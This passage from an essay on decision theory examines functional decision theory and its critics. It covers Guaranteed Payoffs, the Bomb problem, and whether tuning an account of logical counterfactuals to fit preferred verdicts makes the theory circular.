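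An agent can also do worse by following Guaranteed Payoffs. The commenter from MIRI imagines a good predictor who offers an agent a fair coin toss in which she wins $2 or loses $1. She may refuse to pay if she loses, but he pays her when she wins only if he predicts that she would have paid if she had lost. If she follows Guaranteed Payoffs, she refuses to pay whenever she loses, so she makes nothing. If she is willing to pay, she makes an average of 50 cents per toss. The traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker violates the principle as well, since she is already in town when she pays.

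MacAskill can answer that evaluating a disposition is different from evaluating an act. He favours a version of CDT that assesses both, so it may be best to become the kind of person who pays, even though each payment is irrational. Demski replies that the best policy should consist of the best acts. A complete theory of logical counterfactuals would not settle their dispute.

The agent's preferences can also lead to Right in Bomb. If the simulated agent sees a bomb too, the agent may wonder whether she is the simulation. The commenter who asked what the simulation sees notes that she might care only about what happens to her, whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right. Many people are probably selfish in this way, but UDT can't give them this advice because it assigns utilities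 to whole histories of the world without marking which person in each history is the agent.

### Using verdicts to design the theory

Where FDT does depend on logical counterfactuals, its supporters can try to choose an account of them that avoids unwelcome verdicts. Demski describes taking roughly this approach to the complaint that FDT two-boxes too often. He says he is happy to treat such challenges as extra requirements on how logical counterfactuals should behave rather than as objections to the whole project. Researchers can first find an account that recommends one-boxing against strong predictors, and then look for one that does so more widely.

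The danger is that no verdict could then count against FDT. Demski's comments on the predictor who knows only nationalities show how this might happen. He suggests that FDT's supporters may not want to one-box in such a case, but also that other Scots might have chosen differently along with the agent, which would favour one-boxing. Each suggestion is reasonable, but a supporter who can use either one can endorse whichever verdict seems more attractive.

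Adjusting a theory to fit judgments about cases isn't always a mistake. David Lewis designed his ranking of possible worlds to fit what people say would have happened if, for example, someone had struck a match. Causal decision theorists then used the ranking to work out what an agent should do. The results could still surprise them, as Ahmed's bets did. The method becomes circular only if the judgments used to shape the theory are the same recommendations the theory is supposed to justify.

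Some of the requirements on FDT pass this test. The rule that copies of a function change together is plausible for two calculators adding the same numbers, where nobody has anything to gain. Someone can accept it for that reason and then discover that it supports cooperating with a perfect twin. By contrast, suppose a supporter requires that a different output would have changed a predictor's prediction but not a smoker's lesion, only because she wants to one-box and smoke. She has just restated those two verdicts as counterfactuals, so she can't use them as evidence for her account.

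Demski accepts Left in Bomb, which shows that he doesn't adjust the theory every time a verdict seems bad. His requirements could also turn out to be impossible to satisfy together, which would be a discovery. We already know, for example, that FDT can't both one-box against every predictor who beats chance and ignore every lesion.

Neal describes four problems that would make a good test. In the first, a lesion affects people's desire to smoke. In the second, it affects which decision rule they use. In the third, which Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single prediction for all the participants. The fourth is the standard Newcomb problem with categories. Neal thinks FDT should recommend smoking in the first two, but doesn't say which choice it recommends in the others. FDT's supporters could settle their account of logical counterfactuals using only cases where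 they agree about what would have changed, such as those involving calculators and twins. They could then apply it to the impersonal problem, without revising it if they disliked the result.
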